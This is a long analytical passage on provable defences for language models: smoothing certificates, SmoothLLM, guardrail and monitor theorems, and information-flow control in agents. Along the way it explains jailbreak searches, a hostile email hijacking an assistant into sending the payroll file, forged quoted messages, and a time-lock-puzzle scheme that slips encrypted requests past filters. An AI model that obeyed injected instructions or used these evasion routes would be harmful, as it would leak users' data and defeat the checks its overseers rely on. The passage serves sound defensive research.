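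### What is certain and what is only likely

The formula is a theorem that makes no assumption about the classifier, so the radius is certain if p_A and p_B are valid bounds. But it is impossible to run a classifier on every noisy copy of an input, so the bounds are estimated from a sample and hold only with a chosen confidence. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to bound its share, accepting at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. This took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

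The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all n copies get the same label, the best lower bound on p_A at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is then at most 0.75 for 100 copies, 1.23 for 1,000, and 1.9 for 100,000.

An attacker cannot push the chance of a false certificate above 0.1% as long as the noise is fresh for each query and unpredictable to him. This limit applies to each certificate separately, so a thousand certificates may well include a false one.

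The guarantee is also per input, so it covers one image and its neighbours but not the next image. An attacker can still push the vote so close to a tie inside the radius that the sample has no clear winner and the smoothed classifier abstains. Cohen and colleagues note this weakness, which matters for any system that has to give an answer.

Papers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly with a certificate of at least a given radius. At a radius of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues' best ImageNet classifier had a certified accuracy of 49%, compared with 67% ordinary accuracy when nobody attacked. At a radius of 3.0, the best figure was 12%. Each certificate has a proof, but the percentage is a test result, an average over the images the researchers used. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that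 when the same kind of network was trained several times from different random starting points, certified robustness varied much more than ordinary accuracy did. The variation was larger than most of the improvements that new methods report, and a network that did well on one test set did not always do well on another.

### From pixels to words

Words can't be changed by small numerical amounts, so certificates for text instead cover attacks that replace at most R of a prompt's tokens. The noise used for smoothing usually hides tokens, as with the 200-word email, where each copy showed only 10 words.

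Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, apply this to jailbreaks. Their method hides tokens only in the user's part of the prompt and assumes that the attacker cannot change the developer's part. They report that it cut the success rate of a search-based attack on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. They call the certificate "deterministic", although it depends on a sample of masked copies of the prompt and typically allows a 0.1% chance of error.

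The paper's condition for issuing a certificate is also wrong. Let P be the share of copies that contain none of the changed tokens. The attacker controls the other 1 − P of the votes and can move them from the winner to the runner-up, so the winner's lead has to exceed 2(1 − P). The paper's inequality and algorithm require a lead of only 1 − 2P. Suppose a prompt has three words, each of three copies contains a different one, and two of the words look harmful on their own. "Harmful" wins by two votes to one. Replacing one harmful word with a harmless one flips the verdict, yet the prompt meets the paper's condition for a certificate against one replacement. The mistake may be only in the write-up, not the code, but anyone who implements the printed algorithm will issue false certificates.

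*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies language models that act as detectors of harmful requests. One version of the method makes copies of a request, hides each token in each copy with probability β, and averages the detector's scores over the copies. If an attacker changes d tokens, the detector is certain to see the same text as before only in the copies where all d tokens are hidden, which make up a share β^d of the total. The average score after the attack is therefore at least p_A − (1 − β^d), where p_A is the average score before it. With β = 0.1 and two changed tokens, the guaranteed average is only 0.01, even if the detector gave every copy of the original request the top score of 1.

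At an ordinary threshold such as 0.5, a bound that low certifies nothing. Chen and colleagues got positive results by setting the threshold at 0.000046, so the detector calls a prompt harmful if as few as about one noisy copy in 20,000 looks harmful. They chose this value by checking it on harmless prompts, which they state is not an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate. On 50 harmful requests, a detector built on GPT-4o then had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens. Raising the threshold to 0.1 on a set of representative configurations reduced the average radius to zero. The bound for each request uses a million noisy copies and holds with 99% confidence, so the chance that all 50 bounds hold could be as low as 60%.

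A radius of two tokens is more useful than it seems, because replacing two or three key words often makes a harmful request harmless. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that their 50 requests stay harmful within an average radius of 2.12 tokens. The greater problem is that the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. An attacker can rewrite a request in entirely different words and keep its meaning, and no certificate of this kind covers the rewritten version. For attacks that append text to a request, Chen and colleagues' certificate for a Llama 3 detector covered an average of 6.41 replaced tokens within a padded region, but the attacks in their experiments append 20.

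The same study shows why measurements alone are not enough either. One defence it tested, which blocks prompts to which a language model assigns low probability, withstood all the appended strings tuned on an undefended Llama 3 but none of those tuned on the model and filter together. Defences that add randomness withstood 62% to 88% of attacks made with full knowledge of the defence. Chen and colleagues consider these figures too optimistic, because randomness makes working attacks harder to find but does not eliminate them. The measured rate is an upper limit on true robustness and the certificate is a lower limit, and for these defences the gap between them is large.

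### SmoothLLM's assumption about attacks

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses the same voting idea, but its certificate needs an assumption about the attack. It was designed for jailbreaks in which an automated search finds a string of odd characters that makes a model comply when the attacker appends it to a forbidden request. Robey, Wong and colleagues found that these strings are brittle, and that randomly changing 10% of the characters cut the success rate to below 1%. SmoothLLM makes several copies of each prompt, randomly changes some of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then checks whether most of the answers are jailbroken and returns one from the majority. This reduced the success rate of GCG, the best-known search of this kind, from 98% to less than 1% on Vicuna, an open model.

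Robey and colleagues' certificate assumes that each attack string is "k-unstable", meaning that it works if fewer than k of its characters have changed and fails otherwise. The length of the prompt and the number of changed characters then determine α, the probability that the attack fails on one altered copy. The vote stops the attack if it fails on at least half the copies, which has a probability of 99.4% when α = 0.8 and there are ten copies.

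Cohen and colleagues' theorem makes no assumption about the classifier and limits only the size of the attacker's change. The SmoothLLM theorem depends on how the attack behaves, which the attacker controls. A jailbreak written in ordinary sentences can survive a few typos, since the model can still read it. PAIR is an attack of this sort, in which one language model keeps rewording a request until another complies. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. Robey and colleagues call their assumption "simplifying" and say they designed the method for appended strings.

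Kumarappan and Mehrotra (November 2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption that an attack always fails once k or more characters of its string have changed. They used GCG and PAIR attacks on two open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. The success rate fell smoothly as more characters changed, but levelled off above zero. They therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one, "(k, ε)-unstable": once k or more characters have changed, the attack succeeds with probability at most ε. Setting ε to zero gives the original assumption.

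The worked example derives the defence's settings from a security target. An organisation wants to stop at least 95% of GCG attacks on Llama 2, so it sets ε at 5%. The fitted curve for attack success after k random character changes is 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, which falls below 5% at k = 5.49, so k is 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character attack string and 24 random changes, at least six changes land in the string about 98% of the time. One altered copy therefore stops the attack with probability of at least 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93%. At that rate, a vote among ten copies succeeds more than 99.99% of the time.

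That last figure is too optimistic because the 5% is an average over many attack strings, and the formula applies it to each string. If every string survives 5% of alterations, voting helps a great deal. But if 5% of strings survive almost every alteration and the rest survive none, the average is still 5%, yet voting does nothing against those strings and the defence stops only about 95% of attacks. An attacker who can test strings will choose one that survives.

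The revised certificate therefore does not guarantee protection against a new attack, since ε is unknown until someone measures it for that attack. PAIR, for example, needs a higher k than GCG for the same ε. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker does not adapt the string to the altered copies, and they caution that their curves may not carry over to other models or attacks. Their method uses the measured success rate for single copies to predict the rate for the vote, which helps in choosing how many copies to run. The revised certificate is also easier to check than the original, because ε can be measured, while the original relied on the false assumption that an attack always fails after k changes.

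### Verifying the last layer of a guardrail

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to prove something about harmful text in general rather than about the neighbours of one input. This requires a definition of the harmful set, which they built from examples. A typical guardrail classifier turns a message into a long list of numbers, the coordinates of a point in space. Its last layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a score between 0 and 1. Kezins and colleagues trained three such classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, then ran 10,000 known toxic messages through each one and drew a box around the resulting points.

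Checking a whole box takes very little arithmetic. The score is lowest at the corner found by choosing, in each direction, the end of the box that gives the lower score. If that corner scores above the threshold, so does every other point in the box, and the proof is exact.

The check failed for all three classifiers. The boxed region as a whole contained at least one point that the classifier would let through as harmless, at both thresholds the researchers tried and whether they drew a single box or a separate box around each cluster of messages. Such a point need not correspond to any real text, because the worst corner combines the most extreme values found in all directions, and perhaps no message could produce them together. Kezins and colleagues have no way to convert the point back into words.

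The researchers argue that the holes are real because some of the 10,000 toxic messages scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. These scores show that the classifiers miss toxic messages, but they also mean that a single box around all the examples was certain to fail, because it contained those misses. The researchers could have found them just by running the classifier. For Llama, even a box that passed would have covered little, because only 23% of the toxic messages held back for testing fell inside it.

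They also replaced the boxes with a probability distribution, a mixture of bell curves fitted to approximate where the toxic messages lie. Coverage is the share of this distribution that scores above the threshold. The table compares coverage with the classifiers' results on a test set of 100 toxic and 100 harmless messages.

| Classifier | Toxic messages caught | Coverage | Coverage at a lower threshold | Harmless messages flagged at the lower threshold |
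|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85 | 90% | 98% | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 80% | 80% (same threshold) | 3 |
| BERT | 86 | 55% | 100% | 59 |

Coverage is a poor guide to how many toxic messages a classifier catches. Llama caught every toxic message in the test but has 80% coverage, while BERT and GPT-2 caught almost as many and have 55% and 90%. The coverage calculation is exact for the fitted distribution, but that distribution only approximates the messages. BERT has 100% coverage at a threshold where it flags more than half of harmless messages.

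The proof also covers only the last layer, not the much larger part of the network that turns text into points, so a reworded message might land outside every box. Kezins and colleagues point out that kinds of harm missing from the 10,000 examples get no region.

### Whether a certificate makes a system secure

Even a valid certificate may add little security. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, because a certificate measures only the distance to the nearest input with a different label. In a laboratory test, the researcher starts with a clean image and knows its correct label, but a deployed system may receive an input that the attacker has already altered. A wrong label can also have a certificate. They give the example of a useless classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same label with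 75% of the vote, and so certifies every input.

They add that a certificate can show an attacker who sees it where not to search, and that it covers only one kind of change. Rotating an image, for example, can change many pixels without looking suspicious. They worry that people who hear "guaranteed" will drop other precautions, which would make certificates "security theater", but they do not measure whether this happens. They concede that a partial improvement is still an improvement.

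*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes the normal use of a certificate. If an attacker can move an input by at most r, the system certifies the input it receives, uses the label if the certified radius is at least r, and otherwise abstains. When the system uses the label, the clean original lies within r of the received input. The label is constant over that whole region, so the original has the same label, and the system does not need to know whether there was an attack. For text, the direction of the change matters. If the attacker can insert up to five words, the system has to certify the received text against the deletion of up to five.

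Cullen and colleagues accept this for an attacker who is limited in that way, though they note that the shared label may still be wrong. The remaining dispute is whether the limit is realistic. It can be realistic for a photograph with a faint added pattern, or for a form in which an outsider fills in one short field and the company's database supplies the rest. It is not realistic for the hostile email, which has no clean original because the attacker wrote all of it.

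### Guarantees on average

Smoothing requires many runs of the classifier, and Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a certificate that needs fewer runs but gives a weaker guarantee. In their main experiment, ordinary smoothing took 2,000 runs per image and certified 70% of images at a small radius. Their certificate took 51 runs, 50 to choose the label and one to certify it, and certified 56%. It may certify some images whose label an attack has changed, up to a limit of 5% of future inputs on average. The observed rate was 2.3%.

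Zargarbashi and colleagues call the usual guarantee "pointwise" and their own "marginal". With a pointwise guarantee, each certified input has its own proof, apart from a small sampling error. With a marginal guarantee, the errors may all fall on one type of input, such as photographs of one object, and the paper states that the 5% limit does not hold for each class or subgroup. The limit covers any bounded change an attacker makes to an ordinary input, but an attacker who also chooses which inputs to attack can pick the type where the errors are.

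The average guarantee comes from a relative of conformal prediction, the general method behind the conformal calibration that Ray discusses. To limit a guard's false alarms, for example, a developer has the guard score 999 harmless messages and sets the threshold just above the 990th lowest score. If the next harmless message comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has at most a 1% chance of landing in the top ten and setting off a false alarm. This bound is a theorem and holds for any classifier, however bad.

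The only assumption is that the old and new messages are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probabilities. This is reasonable for harmless mail as long as the mail does not change much, but it fails for attacks. The developer could use 999 known attacks in the same way to limit misses to 1%, but that limit is no longer guaranteed if an attacker rewrites his message to score well, because the message's place in the ranking is then not random.

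Work on conformal methods increasingly acknowledges that attacks can void coverage guarantees. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that schedule machine maintenance. The monitor uses a conformal interval to predict how long a machine will last, and computes it from sensor readings alone so that instructions hidden in a retrieved document cannot change it. The paper states that an adversarial change breaks exchangeability, so the interval has no coverage guarantee under attack, and treats it only as a range whose behaviour has been measured on clean data. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), the attacker leaves the input unchanged and exploits the model's tendency to conform through the communication channel. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) addresses the related problem of jailbreaks from sources that the calibration data do not include.

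Zargarbashi and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring only that the clean originals be exchangeable. They then use a smoothing bound to cover any change an attacker makes to an original within the radius. The method works for a slightly altered photograph, but it too requires a clean original.

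## Which policies can be enforced without error

No certificate covers the hostile email, because it has no clean original. Another way to get a guarantee is to write down exactly what the assistant must never output, then build a guard that enforces the rule without mistakes. Whether such a guard can exist depends on the rule, and *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) gives the exact condition.

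### The guard theorem

In the paper's model, a generator takes a prompt and some random choices and returns a text. The generator is "full" if every finite text is a possible output. A policy is a set of forbidden texts. A guard is a program that reads the prompt and the output, always finishes, and either blocks the output or passes it. Four definitions follow:

- A guard is **sound** if it blocks every forbidden output.
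- A guard is **permissive** if it passes every permitted output.
- A guard is **exact** if it is both sound and permissive.
- A policy is **decidable** if some algorithm can take any text and always finish with the right answer to whether the policy forbids it.

A guard that blocks everything is sound, so soundness alone is easy to achieve. By the theorem, an exact guard exists for a full generator if and only if the policy is decidable.

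If an algorithm decides the policy, the guard can simply run it. For the other direction, suppose that somebody has an exact guard and wants to know whether the policy forbids a certain text:

1. Run the generator on every prompt with every set of random choices, one after another, until it outputs the text. The search must end because the generator is full.
2. Give the guard the text, along with the prompt that produced it.
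3. Read the verdict, which is correct because the guard is exact.

These steps are an algorithm that decides the policy, so if no such algorithm exists, neither does an exact guard. The theorem concerns only whether an algorithm exists, so it doesn't matter that the search would be too slow to use in practice.

For an undecidable policy, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, a programmer could make it exact by adding a list of them with the right verdicts. A sound guard never allows a forbidden text, so it must block infinitely many permitted ones. Amer and colleagues show that randomness doesn't help, because a randomized guard gives the wrong verdict at least half the time on at least one text.

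### Phrases, truths and programs

A ban on a fixed list of phrases is a decidable policy. A simple program can check for every phrase in one pass through the text, so an exact guard exists. The keyword filter is still weak against injection because an attacker can reword an instruction into text that the policy permits.

No guard can exactly enforce a policy that forbids every false sentence about whole numbers, addition and multiplication, and no true one. Such a guard would let a program list all the true sentences, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 implies that no program can do this. For the same reason, a model that outputs only true sentences of arithmetic must leave out infinitely many true ones. The theorem does not show that every policy about false statements is undecidable. For example, truth is decidable for sentences that use addition without multiplication.

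Suppose the assistant writes code and the policy forbids any program that would ever delete the user's files. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Take any program X and write a new one that first runs X, without letting it touch any files, and then deletes everything. The new program deletes files exactly when X stops, so a guard that always judged such programs correctly could tell whether any program stops, which is impossible. Amer and colleagues prove that no guard can be error-free for any policy that judges programs only by the actions they perform, apart from policies that forbid all programs or none. The generator need not be full here, as long as it can output every program used in the argument.

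A guard can enforce a policy without error if the policy covers only a fixed number of a program's steps. For example, if the policy forbids programs that delete a file within their first million steps, the guard can run each program for a million steps in an isolated copy of the system and check whether it deletes a file.

None of this shows that prompt injection is undecidable. Amer and colleagues prove a result about messages that lead a recipient to do harm, but they assume a recipient that carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They caution that neither a person nor an agent that reads documents is automatically such a recipient. The theorem also applies only to policies that are already definite sets of texts, and "all hostile emails" is not one.

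*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes the much broader claim that adversarial prompts will evade any policy enforced by a finite set of guardrails. The banned-phrase policy is a counterexample. The proof shows that a checker cannot verify certain true statements about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, but those statements do not concern whether the policy forbids the prompt. NIST (2026), the US standards agency where Vassilev works, presented the result with the advice to search constantly for new weaknesses. The success of adaptive attacks is a better reason to follow that advice.

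### Judging actions as they happen

Amer and colleagues prove a matching theorem for monitors, where the policy is a set of forbidden sequences of actions and every continuation of a forbidden sequence is also forbidden. An exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether any given finite sequence of actions is forbidden.

File deletion is easy to decide in this form because the monitor only has to check whether the next action is a deletion. When the program that runs X and then deletes everything is started, the monitor lets X run. If X stops, the monitor blocks the delete command that follows. If X never stops, there is no deletion to block. The monitor therefore doesn't need to predict whether X will stop, as the guard did.

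A monitor can enforce a policy without error only if someone has listed the harmful actions and the monitor sees every action and can stop it. The violation also has to be the action itself. If the policy forbids sending anyone a program that deletes files when it runs, the monitor has to judge from the program's text, before the message leaves, whether running it would delete files. This is the same problem the guard faces. A second monitor on the recipient's machine could still stop the deletion there.

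| Policy | Control | Can enforcement be exact? |
|---|---|---|
| Output no text with a phrase from a fixed list | Guard | Yes |
| Output no false sentence of arithmetic | Guard | No |
| Output no program that would ever delete a file | Guard | No |
| Output no program that deletes a file in its first million steps | Guard | Yes |
| Delete no file | Monitor | Yes, if it sees and can stop every action |
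| Send no program that would delete a file when run | Monitor | No |

For the email assistant, "never send mail to an address outside the company" is a rule about an action, while "never send a misleading message" is about the message's text, even though a monitor on the send tool would enforce it.

### What the theorem leaves open

A low measured error rate is compatible with the theorem, which concerns the number of mistakes and not how often they occur. For any source of texts, some finite set contains more than 99% of what the source produces. A guard that stores a list of the permitted texts in that set and passes only those would be sound, and it would wrongly block less than 1% of the time. Such a guard exists for every policy, although for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can build the list for every finite set.

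However, a low average error does not protect against an attacker who chooses the texts. Suppose that one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker who gets a forbidden output past the guard half the time, and that each success costs $100,000. The expected loss is then at least $5 per use, even if the guard makes no errors on ordinary texts.

The theorem assumes a full generator, which is also a serious gap between it and deployed systems. A model with a limit on output length has only finitely many possible outputs, and any policy on a finite set is decidable, so an exact guard exists. In principle, it could look up each answer in a table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 200, that table would need about 10^940 entries, but a much shorter program might give the same answers. Amer and colleagues prove that, for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can produce the right guard for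 every length limit. They do not claim that the guard for any particular system would take a lot of computation or be out of reach.

Enforcing a policy without error does not show that the policy is right. A monitor that never lets the payroll file leave the company will also keep it from the outside accountant who needs it, and will let the same salaries out in another document. Amer and colleagues worry most that a strict guard will block something useful. A security tool might block an unfamiliar method that would have revealed a vulnerability, or a filter might suppress an argument that would have exposed a flaw in the filter's own policy. They present both as possibilities and give no actual cases.

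A policy that judges each output separately can also miss harm that comes from combining outputs, even when a guard enforces it without error. *Fundamental Limitations of LLM Censorship Necessitate New Approaches* (Glukhov, Shumailov et al., 2024) describes attacks that split a forbidden request into several harmless-looking ones and then combine the answers.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

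Enforcing a decidable policy can still take too much computation. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) studies a filter that reads each prompt before the model does and has much less computing time than the model. The paper constructs a model, along with attacks on that model that no such filter can detect.

The construction uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. In the original 1996 version, the maker multiplies two large primes to get a number n and picks a random number r. The solution is found by starting with r and squaring t times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. Anyone who doesn't know the primes apparently has to do all t squarings in order, so extra computers don't help. The maker can use the primes to compute the solution much faster.

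The attack then has four steps:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request, using the solution as the key. After some processing, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like a string of random bits.
2. He has a language model write an ordinary prompt. Such a model picks each word partly by chance, and he supplies the bits from the first step in place of its random numbers.
3. The target model works backwards from the words of the prompt to the bits.
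4. It solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot tell these bits from random ones, so it cannot tell the attack prompt from an ordinary one. If it passes 99.9% of ordinary prompts, it also passes about 99.9% of these attacks. This result is stronger than the guard theorem, which gives no error rate.

Its assumptions are also stronger. Nobody has proved that the repeated squaring has no shortcut, and a quantum computer would break this version of the puzzle, though newer versions rest on a problem that may resist quantum computers. The theorem also assumes that the filter is much weaker than the model, which is realistic. Ball and colleagues cite Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. It assumes too that the filter can't see inside the model, which is true of many guards.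 But the first stage of Constitutional Classifiers++ reads the model's internal activity, so the theorem does not cover it.

The theorem's most doubtful assumption is the model itself, which decodes hidden puzzles only because Ball and colleagues designed it to. In an earlier version, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), they concede that the model's behaviour may be contrived, but argue that an outside body, such as a regulator, needs a filter that works for every model, including those it cannot inspect, so a single counterexample is enough. This is a good argument about regulators, but a company protecting its own model needs a filter for that model only, and the theorem does not rule one out. Cruder attacks that hide a request in a simple cipher have worked on real systems, but those are test results that the theorem does not predict.

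Ball and colleagues' second theorem covers filters that read the model's answers. It holds even for a filter with more computing time than the model, but it defines harm by a measure that takes far longer to compute than either the filter or the model has. Their example is a business plan whose harm is hard to judge in advance. They accept that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise in the answer.

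One theorem shows that, if time-lock puzzles exist, nobody can truthfully claim that a fast external filter eliminates harmful prompts for every possible model. It does not rule out that claim for one named model, but the developer has to support it with other evidence. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem when it says that filtered systems "can never be completely safe". The paper that proves the theorem also goes further than its proofs when it concludes that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability.

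### Two situations that look the same

More computing power does not help a guard that lacks the relevant fact. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The assistant should act on the email only if the approval is real, and the guard cannot tell that from the text alone. The same was true of the request to send the March figures to the new accountant.

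The argument is based on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. An attacker can falsify any of these, for example by inventing an approval.

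The theorem compares a situation where an action is appropriate with one where it is not, but where an attacker has produced exactly the same evidence. Because the evidence is identical, the agent acts with the same probability p in both. It carries out the attack with probability p and refuses the legitimate request with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates always add up to 1. For example, an assistant that acts on emailed approvals 10% of the time, when it cannot tell real ones from forgeries, acts on 10% of the forgeries and rejects 90% of the real approvals.

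The proof is short and hard to dispute. But Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that the theorem does not settle whether a given system ever faces two such situations, because that depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker controls and which norm applies. They are less careful in their abstract, where they write that an adversary can "always" construct a suitable context. The informal argument is that attackers can invent endless contexts, while each method of verification covers only some of them. This is plausible for an assistant that may act on any email, but much less so for one with a few permitted actions and a check for each.

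In the paper's own experiment, an attacking model got an email assistant to send mail without the user's permission in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, most often by forging an earlier message from the user in the quoted thread. The assistant had no way to check the quotation. Ordinary code could look in the user's sent folder, where a real message would appear and a forged one would not. Real and forged messages would then produce different evidence, so the theorem would no longer apply to these cases.

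The theorem also leaves one way to eliminate these attacks without verification, which is for the assistant never to act on a claim it can't check. Such an assistant has p = 0 and falls for none of the forgeries, but it also refuses every real approval that arrives by email. To keep the real approvals, a developer has to state which claims the system verifies and how. For refunds, the assistant could look up the approval in the company's records, which works as long as the attacker can't write to them.

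## Information-flow control in AI agents

A monitor can enforce a policy without error if the policy is a definite rule about actions. Information-flow control turns "outsiders must not steer the assistant" into such a rule by tracking where data comes from, so the system doesn't have to recognise hostile emails. Ordinary code labels the data, passes the labels on to whatever the assistant makes from it, and checks them before each tool call. Dorothy Denning worked out the mathematics for conventional programs in 1976. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues apply it to language-model agents in FIDES, a system they built at Microsoft.

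### Labels and how they combine

A FIDES label records the integrity of data (trusted or untrusted) and its confidentiality (public or secret). When a tool or model combines several pieces of data, the result takes the most restrictive integrity and confidentiality values among them. A summary of a trusted, secret memo and an untrusted, public web page is therefore untrusted and secret.

Labels with this structure form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two members have a least upper bound, called their join and written ⊔. Trusted is below untrusted, public is below secret, and data may flow only upwards.

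A secrecy label can also be a list of the people allowed to read the data. The join of two labels is then the intersection of their lists. In the example of the unauthorised sales figures, Microsoft labels Priya's email with the readers {Alex, Priya} and Marco's email with the readers {Alex, Marco}. Only Alex may read a reply based on both, so the assistant may not send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the reply's readers would be Alex and Marco, and the assistant could send it.

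Nobody can reliably determine which part of a language model's input influenced which word of its output, so FIDES labels everything the model outputs with the join of the labels on all the input it has processed.

### One run with a hostile email

Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail and send the summary to their manager. One message contains the hidden instruction to send out the payroll file. In the simplest planner (the part of an agent that chooses the next step), every tool result goes straight into the conversation that the model reads:

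1. The user's request is trusted and public. The model responds with a call to the mail-reading tool, and the call inherits this label. The policy engine, which is ordinary code, allows it.
2. The tool returns the messages. An outsider wrote one of them, so the result is untrusted, and the user is the only person allowed to read all of them.
3. The result enters the conversation, which becomes untrusted and readable by the user alone. Everything the model writes from now on has this label.
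4. The hidden instruction works, and the model asks for the payroll file. The engine allows this because reading a file changes nothing and sends nothing out.
5. The model calls the send tool with the attacker's address. The engine checks the labels before the tool runs and refuses the call.

The model is still following the attacker's instruction at step 5. The refusal does not depend on the model detecting the attack, and rewording the email would not change the label.

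### The two policies

Either of two policies could cause the refusal at step 5. The action policy allows a consequential tool call only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. The confidentiality policy allows a call that sends data only if every recipient may read that data. The table shows how the policies handle a call that sends data, separately and together.

| Sources that influenced the call | Recipient | Action policy | Confidentiality policy | Both required | Either is enough |
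|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted only | May read the data | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Trusted only | May not read it | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Some untrusted | May read the data | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| Some untrusted | May not read it | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The action policy alone does not prevent an assistant that has read only trusted mail from sending the sales figures to Marco by mistake. The confidentiality policy alone stops a hijacked assistant from leaking the figures, but not from deleting files or telling colleagues that a meeting is cancelled. Requiring both policies prevents all of these failures, but also blocks many actions the user wants.

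Accepting either policy can also make sense, because a user who asks for the payroll file to go to an outside accountant, in a conversation that contains no outside text, presumably means it. Computer scientists use the term robust declassification for the rule that data can lose its secrecy only through a decision that untrusted text did not influence. In their tests, Costa and colleagues accept either policy for sending email and messages, and use a weaker form of the action policy for most other tools, including bank transfers. They require both policies for only one tool, which adds people to a calendar event.

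### Hiding text from the planner

The engine would also block the email the user asked for, because by the time the model has a summary for the manager, the conversation is untrusted and the manager is not on the reader list.

FIDES avoids this by keeping restricted data out of the conversation. If a tool result would raise the conversation's label, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, such as `#read_emails_0#`. The planner can use the name in later calls, and the code substitutes the contents just before the tool runs. To get a summary, the planner passes the variable to an isolated model that has no tools. The hostile instruction can corrupt the summary, but it can't make the isolated model call a tool. FIDES stores the summary in another variable, which the planner sends to the manager. Nothing untrusted influenced the choice of tool or recipient,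 so the call is trusted even though the message is not. The policy therefore has to require trust in the call and the recipient but not in the message.

The programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it as separating the choice and order of actions from the processing of untrusted data. In CaMeL, a well-known system of this type, the planning model turns the user's request into a program before any outside data arrives.

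In some tasks, the planner's next step depends on untrusted data. For example, a user may ask the assistant to create a calendar event if any email requests a meeting. The planner can open the variable, but the conversation then becomes untrusted and the engine refuses later consequential calls. A narrower option is to restrict the isolated model's answer to a type, such as yes or no, or one item from a fixed list. Constrained decoding enforces this by letting the model produce only text of the required form. The planner queries the isolated model for whether there is a meeting request and reads the one-word answer. If the answer is yes, the planner has the isolated model extract the date and participants into a variable, then creates the event from that variable.

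The yes or no still comes from an untrusted email, so the strict action policy would block the event. Costa and colleagues add the answer's type to its label and suggest that a policy may accept an untrusted yes or no, because it gives the attacker only one bit of influence. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) similarly lets types such as whole numbers, but not free text, reach the planning model.

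The one-bit exception limits each answer but not the total, because the join of two yes-or-no types is still yes-or-no and the label does not record how many answers the planner has read. Twenty answers give the sender up to 20 bits of influence, enough to choose among about a million combinations. An answer can also have the right form and be false. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, make this point about their own restricted channel and leave the system's operator to decide separately whether to trust the answer. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, object that nobody looking at a given run can tell an intended exception from a real leak. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the version of FIDES they tested, so the exception did not affect their results.

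### Explicit secrecy

Costa and colleagues show that label tracking can enforce a confidentiality property called explicit secrecy. Let d be the state of everything the tools can read or write, such as mailboxes and files. Each item in d is public or secret, and the attacker sees every change to a public item. Two states are low-equivalent, written d₁ =ʟ d₂, if they agree on all public items, even if their secrets differ.

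A run that starts from d₁ makes some sequence of tool calls. Let g be the effect of that same sequence on any starting state. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every run from every d₁,

g(d₁) =ʟ g(d₂) for every d₂ with d₁ =ʟ d₂.

The property holds if changing only the secrets, while the calls stay the same, changes nothing the attacker can see. An agent that emails the payroll file to an attacker violates it, because different salaries would change the text the attacker receives.

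That example assumes that g carries data from one call to the next, but the paper's formal definition fixes each call's arguments at their values in the original run. If the definition is read literally, an agent satisfies it even when it reads the salaries into its conversation and types them into an email, because the replay sends the old salaries whatever the file now contains. Costa and colleagues evidently intend the stronger reading, since they describe the property as the absence of undesired direct flows and their confidentiality policy blocks such an email.

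### What the choice of action reveals

Explicit secrecy allows an agent to reveal a secret through its choice of actions. Suppose the assistant has read only trusted data, including a confidential file that records whether a merger will go ahead. A public notice about opening hours is stored in a variable. The assistant sends the notice to one outsider, Alice, if the merger is going ahead, and to another, Bob, if it is not.

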